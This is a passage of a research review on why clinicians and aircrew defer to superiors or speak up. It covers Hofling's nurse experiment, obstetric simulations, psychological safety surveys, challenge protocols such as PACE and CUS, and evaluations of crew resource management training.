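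### A telephone order for twice the maximum dose

Decades earlier, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tried a similar design on working nurses who did not know they were in a study. According to Simply Psychology's description of the 1966 experiment, a caller who gave his name as Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the 10-milligram daily maximum on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules banned telephone orders for medication, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list.

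Of the 22 nurses, 21 set about giving the dose before a hidden observer stopped them. Astroten was a sugar pill the researchers had invented, so no patient was at risk. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses at a different hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

The interviews after the experiment point to two different failures, although people usually cite it as a demonstration of obedience. About half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed it but dismissed their doubt because they assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Fear comes into their account of the rule against telephone orders. They said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. The interviews took place within about half an hour, but nurses who had just learned of the deception had good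 reason to say that they had missed the overdose rather than that they had been afraid to ask about it.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the telephone call under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work, and almost all of the nurses declined to give the overdose.

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses telephoned | 22 | 18 |
| Caller | A doctor whom none of them had met | Used the name of a real doctor they knew |
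| Drug | Astroten, which did not exist | Valium, which they knew well |
| Consulting a colleague | Ended the trial | Allowed |
| Prepared to give the overdose | 21 | 2 |

A nurse who knows Valium can recognise a dangerous dose without reading the box and knows what it would do to the patient. This knowledge helps with both failures in Hofling's interviews, because it makes the error easier to notice and gives the nurse a reason to question the assumption that the doctor must be right. A colleague can help in the same two ways, by spotting what the nurse missed or by agreeing that the dose looks wrong, and also makes refusing less lonely. The effect of using the name of a doctor the nurses knew is harder to interpret. It could have made the order more convincing, or it could have made nurses suspicious because that doctor would not prescribe such a dose.

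Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. The two studies were also eleven years apart, and both samples were small. Still, the fall from 21 of 22 nurses to 2 of 18 is too large to attribute to chance, and it makes Hofling's figure a poor general estimate of how often nurses obey dangerous orders.

More recent interviews give some support to the idea that a second person can make refusal easier, and suggest why. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) studied eight obstetric residents in Ottawa. In a simulation, each saw an abnormal fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean section, while the supervising physician, played by a more senior resident, preferred to wait. Several residents said that on a real ward they would have gone to another doctor or to the charge nurse, who was not in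 the scenario. One explained that support from nurses meant "I'm not the only person on my island who's thinking like this." Another hoped that the charge nurse's opinion would influence the physician. These are accounts of what eight people thought they would do, and Hofling's comparison group shows that such predictions can be wrong.

### Objecting in front of a patient who is awake

The residents in Ottawa objected in three ways. Some reported the clinical facts and left the decision to the physician. Others arranged the facts to lead the physician towards a caesarean without seeming to question her judgement. One of these residents avoided saying anything as explicit as "this baby might die". A third group argued openly for the operation and talked about the patient as their own responsibility.

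Residents who took the first two approaches found ways to accept the result. Those who had reported the facts told themselves that the decision now belonged to the physician. One who had failed to persuade her decided that waiting would probably have made no difference. This worries Garber and colleagues, because training is supposed to make doctors quicker to recognise urgency and readier to take responsibility. A resident who plays down the danger to make inaction bearable may come to believe that the danger is small, and so stop being concerned.

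Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024), in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, argue that hinting at a concern can be a sensible choice in some settings, although most writing on speaking up treats hints as a weaker substitute for plain speech. A woman in labour hears everything the staff say, usually with a family member beside her, whereas pilots can argue without their passengers hearing and surgical patients are often unconscious.

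The evidence comes from 13 runs of a simulated obstetric emergency at a hospital in London, Ontario, with 39 participants. In each run, the obstetrician leading the team had secret instructions to make five errors of judgement or professionalism. These included responding late to a call for help, asking for a drug the patient should not have, and leaving during the emergency. The residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors rarely challenged these errors directly. Some went along with them, and others hinted at their concerns.

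Participants described several kinds of hint. A resident might claim to be uncomfortable doing something and ask the obstetrician to do it, or ask a question "for my own learning". A nurse might state a fact without comment, such as how long the baby's heart rate had been low. One family doctor found such remarks useful because they broke through tunnel vision. An obstetrician recalled walking into a room where the nurse had already prepared the paperwork for a caesarean and understanding at once what the nurse thought. Having the paperwork ready also saved time if the obstetrician agreed.

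In interviews, both senior and junior staff said they preferred hinting to open disagreement, because they feared that a direct challenge would frighten the patient and damage her trust in the team. Keeping the patient calm helps in an emergency, and a hint can correct the error without these harms if the leader understands it.

Some residents also had fears that would exist even with an unconscious patient. One compared a direct challenge to "swearing at your parents", and another feared that a senior doctor would hate them for the rest of their training. Residents may therefore have cited concern for the patient partly because it sounded more respectable than fear, and interviews are a poor way to tell the two apart. Taylor and colleagues were uneasy that participants talked about the patient mostly as an audience for the team and rarely as someone to protect.

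The simulations also gave a reason to doubt that hints work. The obstetricians had made the errors on purpose and were waiting for someone to object, yet they recognised some of the hints as challenges only when the team discussed the scenario afterwards. A leader who is tired and doesn't know about the error seems likely to miss more. A nurse in the study remembered a real case in which she had tried to signal her worries without upsetting an anxious patient, and the team did not notice.

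Taylor and colleagues mainly propose that senior staff learn to recognise hints and treat them as concerns that need an answer. They do not claim that hints work better than direct challenges. Their proposal puts some of the work on the person with more power, but it depends on leaders being able to listen while they are making a mistake. A hint therefore makes most sense as a first attempt, when there is time for a second and the speaker is ready to be blunter. In Violato's simulation, though, a third of the students never became blunter. The actor had instructions to ignore hints, however, so the simulation can't show how often a real doctor would have responded to one.

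### How the simulations differ from acting on a score

People in a simulation may find it easier to stay silent than they would on a ward, because no patient can die, but they may also find it easier to speak up, because there is less risk to their careers. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, an earlier paper by the team that ran the London simulations, doesn't claim that participants behaved as they would in practice.

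Some participants may also guess what the researchers want. Violato and colleagues asked their students whether they had, and excluded one who had guessed correctly. Their actors were new to the procedure and sometimes performed it so badly that students told them the tube was the wrong way round. Several of these students still did not tell the doctor to stop. In Ottawa, residents deferred to a colleague they knew was only a year or two ahead of them, because she was the supervising physician in the scenario. "I mean at the end she's a staff," one said. This could mean that the role alone carries authority, or only that the residents were good at playing along.

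Who plays the senior role also matters. Garber and colleagues cite another simulation in which respiratory therapists were more likely to challenge a female physician than a male one, and more likely to do so assertively. The doctors in Violato's study were all white men between 40 and 60, whom the researchers picked because they looked authoritative, so the results may overstate how hard it is to challenge other senior colleagues.

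In these simulations, researchers usually make sure the participant can see the error, which is the most important difference from situations involving machine outputs. Barzallo Salazar's students had practised burning before cutting, Sydor's residents knew that the patient had refused blood, and Violato's students could read the falling oxygen level on a monitor.

As a result, these studies mostly measure what happens after someone has noticed a problem. They are a poorer guide to how people act when they receive a risk score without the data behind it. Suppose 100 people each receive a wrong score and only 10 realise it. If encouragement raised the share of those 10 who speak up from 30 to 82 percent, as in the surgical trial, about 8 people would object instead of 3, but the 90 who had not noticed the error would still act on the score.

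Hofling's nurses come closest to the situation of a clinician using a risk score, because they had never heard of Astroten and had no experience of its normal dose. The dose limit was printed on the box, but about half of those who complied missed it. A risk score often comes with no such limit to check it against.

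## Surveys and field studies of psychological safety

Simulated emergencies last a few minutes and often involve people who have never worked together, whereas staff on a real ward have had months or years to see how their colleagues respond to questions and mistakes. In Amy Edmondson's early study of hospital teams, a nurse who worked with toxic drugs said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about an error. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" These nurses differed in psychological safety, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.

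### Seven statements and 51 teams

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, wrote a questionnaire that many later researchers have adapted. It has seven statements about the respondent's team, including these four:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."
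- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

People rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Agreeing that mistakes are held against people, or that it is hard to ask for help, lowers the score. A team's score is the average of its members' scores.

Edmondson gave the questionnaire to teams at an American office furniture maker, and 427 people in 51 teams replied. She also surveyed two or three managers outside each team who received its work. Teams that felt safer reported more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and looking for information elsewhere. The correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour was 0.80 (the maximum is 1) when team members rated their own team's behaviour, and 0.60 when the outside managers rated it. For psychological safety and performance, the corresponding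 correlations were 0.72 and 0.47.

The lower figures, which use managers' ratings, are probably the better guide. The higher figures come from people who answered both sets of questions on one form. Someone who is happy in a team tends to mark everything favourably, which raises the correlation even if the two things being measured have little to do with each other. Managers' ratings avoid this problem, but managers could not see everything a team did. Their ratings of learning and performance were also so similar, with a correlation of 0.81, that the managers may have been giving one general impression twice.

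The statements also overlap. Being able to "bring up problems" counts towards psychological safety, while speaking up "to test assumptions" counts towards learning behaviour. Edmondson found that the two sets of statements formed statistically separate groups, but a team that agrees with one of these two statements could hardly disagree with the other. Only two of the seven statements about learning behaviour concern open disagreement, and neither mentions telling a superior that they are wrong.

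About 39 percent of the variation in people's psychological safety scores was between teams, and the rest was between members of the same team. A team with a good average can therefore include a junior member who is afraid to speak up.

Edmondson surveyed the teams once, so she could not tell whether feeling safe led people to speak up or the other way round. She thought both probably happen, since people who take a risk and aren't punished will feel safer the next time.

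Later studies have mostly found that psychological safety and openness go together. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites Frazier and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of 117 studies as confirming that psychological safety predicts information sharing, learning behaviour and creativity. But sharing information is usually easier than contradicting a senior colleague, so psychological safety may not predict both equally well.

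### What leaders do

*Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (Edmondson, 2003) examined why some cardiac surgery teams at 16 hospitals were more successful than others in adopting a new, less invasive way to operate in the late 1990s. According to a summary by Psych Safety, Edmondson drew on 165 interviews with surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. Teams whose members found it easier to speak up did better, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.47 on two measures of success. With 16 teams, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8. Edmondson treated these results as a test of whether her ideas were plausible, not as conclusive evidence.

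The interviews are more useful as evidence about leaders. Some surgeons motivated people by explaining why the new technique was worth the trouble. Some also played down their power by admitting that they made mistakes and asking other professions for their views. In one hospital, a nurse dropped a vein graft on the floor during an operation. The surgeon said nothing and went to harvest another. People across the hospital were still telling the story when the researchers came. Everyone in the room could see the mistake, so the nurse didn't have to decide whether to report it. But the surgeon's response may have changed how others expected him to react to mistakes they could hide.

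In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) introduced the term "leader inclusiveness" for words and deeds that invite other people's contributions and show appreciation for them. They argued that leaders need to do both, because junior staff will assume nothing has changed if they aren't invited to contribute, and an invitation soon loses its effect if the leader reacts badly to what people say.

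In a survey of staff at 23 intensive care units for newborns in the United States and Canada, physicians felt psychologically safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Judging from the published correlation, physicians scored about half a point higher than the other two groups on a seven-point scale. The gap was smaller in units where the physicians in charge were more inclusive, mainly because nurses and therapists there felt safer.

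Only nurses and therapists rated the physicians' inclusiveness in this analysis. Edmondson said in a 2013 talk that the leaders had also rated themselves, but that the researchers threw those ratings out "because they always rate themselves well no matter what". *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in Europe and the United States consistently report better collaboration than nurses do. A hospital that asks only its senior staff whether people can speak freely will probably get an overly positive answer.

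Leaving out the physicians' ratings has a drawback, because the nurses and therapists who rated their leaders also supplied most of the psychological safety scores. High morale from some other cause, such as good staffing, could raise both sets of scores. The surgical trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly varying the surgeon's manner. Its result makes it more plausible that leaders cause some of the differences between units, although the trial tested only a few remarks before one operation, not a leader's behaviour over years.

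### What the concern is about

People who speak up about one kind of problem may keep quiet about another. In *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats*, Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues (2017) surveyed interns and residents at six American academic medical centres. Of the 1,800 people invited, 47 percent replied.

In *To err is human. To speak up?*, an article for the American Medical Association, Murphy describes how the trainees responded to two short scenarios. In one, a colleague breaks sterile technique while placing a central catheter, a tube into a large vein. In the other, a colleague texts instead of paying attention on a ward round. About nine in ten trainees would speak up about the catheter to a nurse, intern or resident, and about six in ten would speak up to an attending, the senior physician responsible for the patient. Only 9 percent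 would speak to an attending about the texting.

The trainees' view of how dangerous texting was does not explain that difference. Martinez and colleagues looked at 251 trainees who saw a high potential for harm. Of these, 71 percent would raise the sterile technique with an attending, but only 20 percent would raise the texting.

The researchers also asked about real events. Three quarters of the trainees had seen unprofessional behaviour and about half had seen a more traditional safety threat. Among those who had seen each problem, 46 percent said they had spoken up about the behaviour and 71 percent about the safety threat. (The 71 percent matches the figure from the scenarios by coincidence.) The gap is smaller than in the scenarios, perhaps because the real events involved colleagues of all ranks and not just attendings.

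Martinez told Murphy that people may see unprofessional behaviour as deliberate and a sign of someone's character, so they expect a more confrontational response. The trainees' answers fit this, as 58 percent named fear of conflict as a barrier to speaking up about behaviour, compared with 42 percent for safety threats. The NTSB had offered a similar explanation for first officers who would point out a misplaced switch but not a captain's bad decision. A simpler possibility is that sterile technique has clear rules and a colleague can fix a breach on the spot with new gloves or drapes, whereas a doctor reading a phone might be checking a test result. The researchers used only one scenario of each kind, so they could not separate embarrassment from doubt about whether anything was wrong.

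*Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* found a gap in the same direction. In this survey, 70.4 percent of trainees said colleagues encouraged them to raise concerns about safety, and 56.8 percent said colleagues encouraged them to raise concerns about unprofessional behaviour. Most trainees did not find it difficult to speak up about either.

Some people speak up on one occasion and stay silent on another. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 68.9 percent had stopped a colleague from making an error in the previous month, while more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. Those figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some trainees had done both.

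In the American survey, trainees with a positive view of teamwork on their unit had 1.9 times the odds of saying they would speak up about the sterile technique. If half of the other trainees would speak up, about 66 percent of those with the positive view would. A good climate for raising safety concerns was independently linked to 1.5 times the odds. Neither measure predicted speaking up about the texting, which was linked only to a good climate for raising concerns about unprofessional behaviour. Telling staff that they are free to raise safety concerns may therefore do little to encourage them to raise concerns that they don't think of as safety matters.

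### Knowing less and fearing more

Questionnaires are better at showing that people defer than at showing why. For *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, Troughton, Mariano and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 staff at a group of London hospitals and asked, among other things, whether they could question a superior's infection control.

Surgeons described their training as an apprenticeship in which trainees assume that the consultant (a fully qualified senior doctor in Britain) has better knowledge. One surgeon described a trainee's thinking as "He or she knows more than I do." For other operating theatre staff, the main obstacle to speaking up was fear of offending the surgeon or provoking a bad reaction. A scrub nurse, who hands the surgeon instruments, said, "I know it's not right, but I just prefer to not say anything." The nurse added that surgeons "have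 the knife, they have the power".

This is close to Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence. The trainee treats the consultant's behaviour as evidence that it is correct, while the nurse has already decided that it is wrong. The nurse might speak up if the consultant were kinder, but the trainee would also need a reason to believe that a consultant can be mistaken about this.

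But the evidence for the division is thin. The remark about trainees came from a consultant in plastic surgery rather than a trainee, and Troughton and colleagues report that junior surgeons also feared a bad reaction. Surgeons may find it harder to admit to fear than to say that the boss knows best. The researchers invited 68 people and interviewed 20, who may have been more comfortable talking about hierarchy than the rest.

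Interviewees said it was easier to speak up when they could point to a guideline or good evidence. This could help with both obstacles, because it gives a trainee grounds for doubt and makes the conversation less personal for someone who is afraid. Specialists from outside the surgical team found it even easier to challenge a surgeon. A consultant microbiologist was happy to question a surgeon's choice of preventive antibiotic, and an infection pharmacist said that a junior pharmacist without that specialism would probably find it difficult. Both specialists had their own expertise and did not depend on the surgeon for a place in the team.

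### Silence among aircrew

Airlines had been training crews to speak up for about three decades when Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members for *Silence That May Kill*. The crew members said they had stayed silent in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure, such as the need to stay on schedule.

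Captains reported the least silence. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, reported the most, with flight attendants in between. Rank alone doesn't explain this, since flight attendants reported less silence than the pursers above them. Pursers may deal with the captain more often and so have a working relationship to consider that flight attendants don't, but this is a guess.

Bienefeld and Grote counted each occasion separately, whereas Noort and colleagues counted whole flights and found a voiced concern in nearly all the accident transcripts they studied. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a first officer spoke up about the weather but not about the captain's approach speed, the flight's transcript would contain a voiced concern, but the officer would still report silence on one of the two occasions.

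Memory could bias the figure of one half in either direction. In the plank experiments, volunteers erred towards saying that they had spoken up, and the same error here would mean that the true rate of silence is higher. But people may also remember for years an occasion when they stayed silent, and forget the many times they mentioned something small and the captain dealt with it.

Predictions are even less reliable, as Hofling's telephone experiment showed. The trainees' answers about the catheter and the texting are predictions, so they are better evidence of which situation is harder to speak up in than of how many people would speak up.

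### Psychological safety and the use of AI

Reich and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm about psychological safety and their use of AI tools. About 56 percent said they used such tools at work. Employees who scored one point higher on psychological safety had 30 percent higher odds of using them, equivalent to a rise from about 56 to 62 percent for someone with an average chance of use. The link is modest, because one point is a large difference in this sample, where the standard deviation was 0.6.

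Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it. Reich and colleagues suggest that trying an unfamiliar tool means risking mistakes in front of colleagues, and that once people have started, usefulness and habit matter more. As in the furniture company study, employees answered all the questions on one form at one time, so the survey cannot show that feeling safe led anyone to try AI.

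Starting to use a tool is also different from objecting to its output. Reich and colleagues did not ask employees whether they had ever found an output wrong, told anyone or refused to act on it. They also did not ask how safe employees would feel under an algorithmic leader, or whether managers used software to monitor them. In a firm whose managers want everyone to use AI, declining to try it may take more courage than trying it. Psychological safety could then make people more willing both to try the tool and to reject its output, but a survey of adoption would measure only the first effect.

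### Errors that nobody noticed

Every survey described here depends on people knowing that there was something to say. Toy, Daly Guris and colleagues (2019) at least tried to ask about noticing problems in *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up*. They gave 60 anaesthesia residents and 21 senior anaesthetists at an American hospital statements about their confidence in recognising and communicating problems during surgery, and about assertiveness, such as whether it is better to defer to senior staff.

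On a five-point scale, confidence rose from 3.6 among the most junior residents to 4.3 among the most senior and 4.6 among the senior anaesthetists. Assertiveness was about 2.6 in all three years of residents and 3.6 among the senior anaesthetists. Residents seem to become surer of their judgement during training without becoming more willing to oppose a superior. However, each year's scores come from different people, and a question about deferring to senior staff means something different to senior staff themselves. The residents' flat assertiveness scores are also hard to reconcile with the simulation by Sydor and colleagues, in which final-year residents challenged a wrong order much more effectively than second-year residents did. Perhaps the final-year residents there were more certain that the order was wrong, rather than bolder by temperament.

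People who are confident that they notice errors may still miss them. A resident who regularly misses a falling blood pressure has no way of knowing it and could give the highest score. Toy and colleagues then asked people how likely they were to speak up in three scenarios, two of which began with the respondent already having noticed a mistake in the patient's care.

Surveys that leave out unnoticed errors can make a dangerous ward look better than a safe one. Suppose two wards each have 20 errors in a month. On the first, staff notice 4 and mention all of them. On the second, staff notice 16 and mention 12. A survey would find no silence on the first ward and silence a quarter of the time on the second, even though staff there mentioned three times as many errors. Similarly, staff who trust a risk score so completely that they have stopped checking it could truthfully report that they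 had never kept a doubt about it to themselves. To tell their ward from one where the score is accurate, researchers would need a separate count of the score's errors, either from patient records or by planting some.

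## Trials of challenge training and structured protocols

A junior team member who wants to point out an error may still not know how to put it, or what to do if the senior carries on regardless. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation reports that speakers at its workshop listed not knowing "what to say or how to say it" among the barriers to speaking up. Challenge protocols specify both the wording and the next step in advance. Airlines and hospitals have taught them for decades, usually as part of a longer course on teamwork. Trials show that people can learn the wording, but it is harder to show that they use it at work, and harder still to show that it reduces deaths.

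### Three protocols

The *two-challenge rule* came from aviation, after accidents in which co-pilots had failed to challenge the captain successfully. In its original form it has three steps:

1. The first officer states the concern.
2. If the captain gives no adequate answer, the first officer states it again.
3. If the captain still gives no adequate answer, the first officer takes the controls.

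The third step treats a captain who has ignored two warnings as incapacitated, much as if he had fainted. The first officer only has to count the ignored warnings, without judging the captain's competence in the middle of an approach.

An operating theatre has no second set of controls, and not all doctors accept that a trainee may take over from a supervisor. An article on the medical website KevinMD (2013) suggests that the trainee could instead call a mentor, an administrator or another senior doctor who can step in. This only works if someone answers, and according to *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025), nursing staff can struggle even to reach the clinician responsible for a deteriorating patient.

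Trainers often combine the rule with advocacy and inquiry, in which the speaker states a concern and then asks for the other person's reasoning. A resident might say, "Her blood pressure is 70 and I'm worried that another dose will lower it further. How do you see it?" The question makes the challenge more polite and allows for the possibility that the senior knows something the resident doesn't.

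*CUS* is a set of three increasingly serious phrases: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". The speaker gives a reason with each. A nurse might say she is concerned about a patient's breathing, then that she is uncomfortable leaving him on the ward, and finally that keeping him there is a safety issue.

The phrases are ordinary English, so they work as an alarm only if the listener knows what they mean. CRICO's *An approach to speaking up*, guidance from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, recommends that each work area agree on a standard way to raise concerns and that leaders accept this language. The obstetricians in the London, Ontario simulations missed some hints even though they were expecting objections. An agreed phrase should be harder to miss, unless staff use it so often that listeners stop noticing it.

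Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed *PACE* (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) in the 1990s as a way for co-pilots to escalate concerns in steps. Suppose a patient's consent form and scan both show a hernia in the left groin, but the surgeon is standing over the right groin and asks the scrub nurse for the scalpel.

| Step | What the nurse does | What the nurse says |
|---|---|---|
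| Probe | Asks a question that may lead the surgeon to find the error | "Which side are we doing?" |
| Alert | States the discrepancy | "The consent form says left, and this is the right groin." |
| Challenge | Objects to the plan and proposes another | "I don't think we should cut yet. We need to check the form and the scan." |
| Emergency | Tells the surgeon to stop, and acts | "Stop. This is the wrong side." The nurse keeps the scalpel and sends for another senior surgeon. |

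The nurse moves to the next step only if the surgeon has not dealt with the concern. The surgeon might answer the alert by explaining that the patient has a hernia on each side and signed a second form that morning. The nurse can then check that form and hand over the scalpel. If the blade were already at the skin, the nurse would start with "Stop".

Such a sequence could have helped Violato's students. Those who kept reading out the falling oxygen level were repeating the alert step of PACE without moving on to the challenge.

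All three protocols work only if somebody already has a concern. Probing helps a nurse who is puzzled, because asking a question commits the nurse to very little. But a nurse who has not read the consent form has nothing to ask about. A pause before the first cut, in which the team reads out the patient's name, the operation and the side, would help that nurse more.

### From charm school to error management

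Airlines taught assertiveness as part of crew resource management. Helmreich and colleagues divide the first two decades of these courses into five generations. United's 1981 course borrowed from the Managerial Grid, a corporate seminar in which managers diagnosed their own leadership style. Courses of this kind gave little guidance on what to do in a cockpit, and some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". In one popular exercise, "Lost on the Moon", pilots ranked supplies by their usefulness for survival.

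In the second generation, which began around 1986, airlines such as Delta taught topics closer to flying, including how to brief a crew and keep track of a changing situation. They also changed the name from "cockpit resource management" to "crew resource management" (CRM). In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and some added lessons on cockpit automation. For the fourth generation, the American regulator let airlines design their own pilot training if they built CRM into the technical lessons and had crews practise it in full simulated flights. Several airlines also added CRM behaviours to their checklists.

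Helmreich and colleagues thought that the purpose of CRM had been lost. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better." They advocated a fifth generation of CRM that returned to the reason for working together, which was to manage error. It was based on the premise that people will always make errors, and it taught crews to avoid errors, to trap those they made before any harm was done, and to limit the consequences of the rest.

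A pilot might enter the wrong waypoint (a point on the route) into the flight computer, which could then fly the aircraft into a mountain. A careful briefing on the approach might prevent the wrong entry. If it doesn't, a colleague who checks the entry before the computer acts on it can catch the mistake. If nobody catches it then, a crew that keeps monitoring its position may still notice in time to climb. Assertiveness courses had mainly addressed the failure to speak up, but cross-checking and monitoring also help crews notice errors.

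Helmreich and colleagues wanted airlines not to punish honest mistakes, because crews will discuss their errors only if they can do so without being punished. A confidential reporting programme at American Airlines received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. The group's later model, in *Culture, Error, and CRM*, also covers threats, which are hazards such as bad weather that a crew has to manage even if it has made no mistake. Airlines call the combined approach threat and error management.

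### What CRM training changes

Researchers usually evaluate such courses by asking whether people liked the training, whether they learned from it, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation became safer. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts from aviation. People generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the way the trainers wanted. An update by Salas's group, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. People still liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. The researchers could not tell from either review whether the training had made anyone safer.

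In *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008), Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. A large effect is conventionally 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 79 percent of untrained people. A medium effect is about 0.5, which would put that person ahead of about 69 percent.

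These results are compatible with the mixed findings of 2006, because an average effect can be large even when several studies find no effect. A meta-analysis is also limited to evaluations that report enough data, and those may not be typical. The effects are those of whole courses, so they don't show how much of the change in behaviour consisted of juniors challenging captains.

Where researchers measure behaviour also matters. Helmreich and colleagues note that a crew can cooperate well in a simulator, with an examiner watching and their licences at risk, and then not do so on an ordinary flight. They put more trust in audits in which observers ride along on normal flights and the pilots face no penalty. Such audits showed that CRM did change behaviour when it included simulator practice and refresher courses. Many pilots had also learned in class to verify changes to the flight computer's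 programming, and to fly by hand when things got busy instead of reprogramming it, but the audits found that a significant percentage did neither.

When the researchers surveyed pilots again several years after their first course, the pilots' attitudes had slipped, even at airlines that ran refreshers. A small group of pilots at every airline rejected CRM from the start, and remedial training had little effect on them. These pilots matter more than their number suggests, because first officers most need to be able to challenge captains who don't want to be challenged.

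American courses also worked badly in some other countries. Helmreich and colleagues wrote that where power distance is high, telling first officers to be assertive "may fall on deaf ears" because questioning a captain shows disrespect. This fits the accident transcripts, in which listening improved after 1981 only at airlines from low power distance countries. Pilots from cultures that accept steep hierarchies or prefer firm rules also questioned cockpit automation less and were less willing to switch it off. Deference to a captain and reliance on a machine may therefore share some causes, although national averages can't show that the same pilots do both.

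### Why accident rates cannot settle it

Crashes are too rare to test CRM by checking whether trained crews crash less often. Suppose an airline makes 200,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights. Over ten years it would expect two accidents, or one if training halved the risk. It would still have about a 14 percent chance of no accidents in that decade if the training did nothing, and about a 63 percent chance of at least one if the training halved the risk.

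Combining data from many airlines gives more accidents to count but makes the effect of training hard to isolate. Airlines taught different courses and introduced them at different times, while they were also buying more reliable aircraft and better warning systems. Once regulators required CRM, there were no comparable untrained airlines left. Reports of smaller incidents are more plentiful, but pilots file them voluntarily, so a rise could mean that pilots made more errors or that they reported more of them.

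### Residents and specialists in Boston

Simulations let researchers observe challenges more closely. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues published *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, a study of about 40 anaesthesia residents. Each resident worked through a simulated case with chances to challenge a senior anaesthetist, a surgeon and a nurse. In the debriefing, instructors taught the two-challenge rule together with advocacy and inquiry, and stressed that everyone in the room shares responsibility for the patient. In a second case with new chances to speak up, the residents challenged the senior doctors more often and more effectively than in the first.

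Several of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial with qualified anaesthetists, reported in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016). The 71 participants were on a mandatory course in crisis management. One group took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, with a lecture, discussion and role-play, before working through a simulated case. The other group took the workshop after the case. The case included three occasions to speak up, one involving a surgeon, one a nurse and one a fellow anaesthetist. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

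| | Pian-Smith, 2009 | Raemer, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 40 residents | 71 qualified anaesthetists |
| Teaching | Debriefing on a case they had just handled | 50-minute workshop |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | Workshop before the test (35) or after it (36) |
| Result | More and better challenges to senior doctors | No significant difference |

Part of the gain in 2009 may have come from practice. Anyone doing a second case is more used to the simulator and has a better idea of what the instructors want, and the study had no group that did two cases without the lesson to separate this effect from the lesson's. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that Pian-Smith's team had also told the residents they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and had therefore expected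 much higher scores.

The teaching also differed. A resident who has just watched a surgeon make a mistake and said nothing can discuss their own silence, whereas a workshop deals with other people's. Qualified anaesthetists may also have habits that are hard to change in 50 minutes. The later trial may also have been too small. Only a quarter of its participants spoke up to their anaesthetist colleague, and a trial with groups of this size could easily have missed a true rise of 20 percentage points.

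Rank is probably also part of the explanation. Residents have superiors to fear, and the lesson gave them permission to challenge those superiors. The qualified anaesthetists were dealing with a colleague of similar standing and a nurse who had no power over their careers, yet many still did not speak. O'Donovan and McAuliffe note that participants in both studies were less likely to speak up to the nurse, and suggest that they did not appreciate the nurse's role. If a steep gradient were the only obstacle, participants should have found the nurse easiest to correct.

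In the debriefings, the obstacles to speaking up that the anaesthetists mentioned most included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. Only the last is clearly fear. They said it was easier to speak up when they were certain about the consequences, had a second opinion or had a set form of words, although learning such wording had made no measurable difference to the group as a whole. A phrase such as "I'm uncomfortable" can help people express a doubt, but it doesn't help them decide whether the doubt is justified.

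A later study makes it less likely that practice alone explains the residents' improvement. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, compared anaesthesia residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor with residents given only general teamwork training. Those with the specific training did better in a simulated emergency. Challenge training therefore seems to work on trainees, at least in a simulator and for a while, but the evidence that it works on their seniors is much weaker.

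### Deaths after surgery in veterans' hospitals

The best-known evidence on patients comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans. It introduced team training in stages, so hospitals still waiting for the training could serve as a comparison. Julia Neily and colleagues reported the results in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), using records of 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008.

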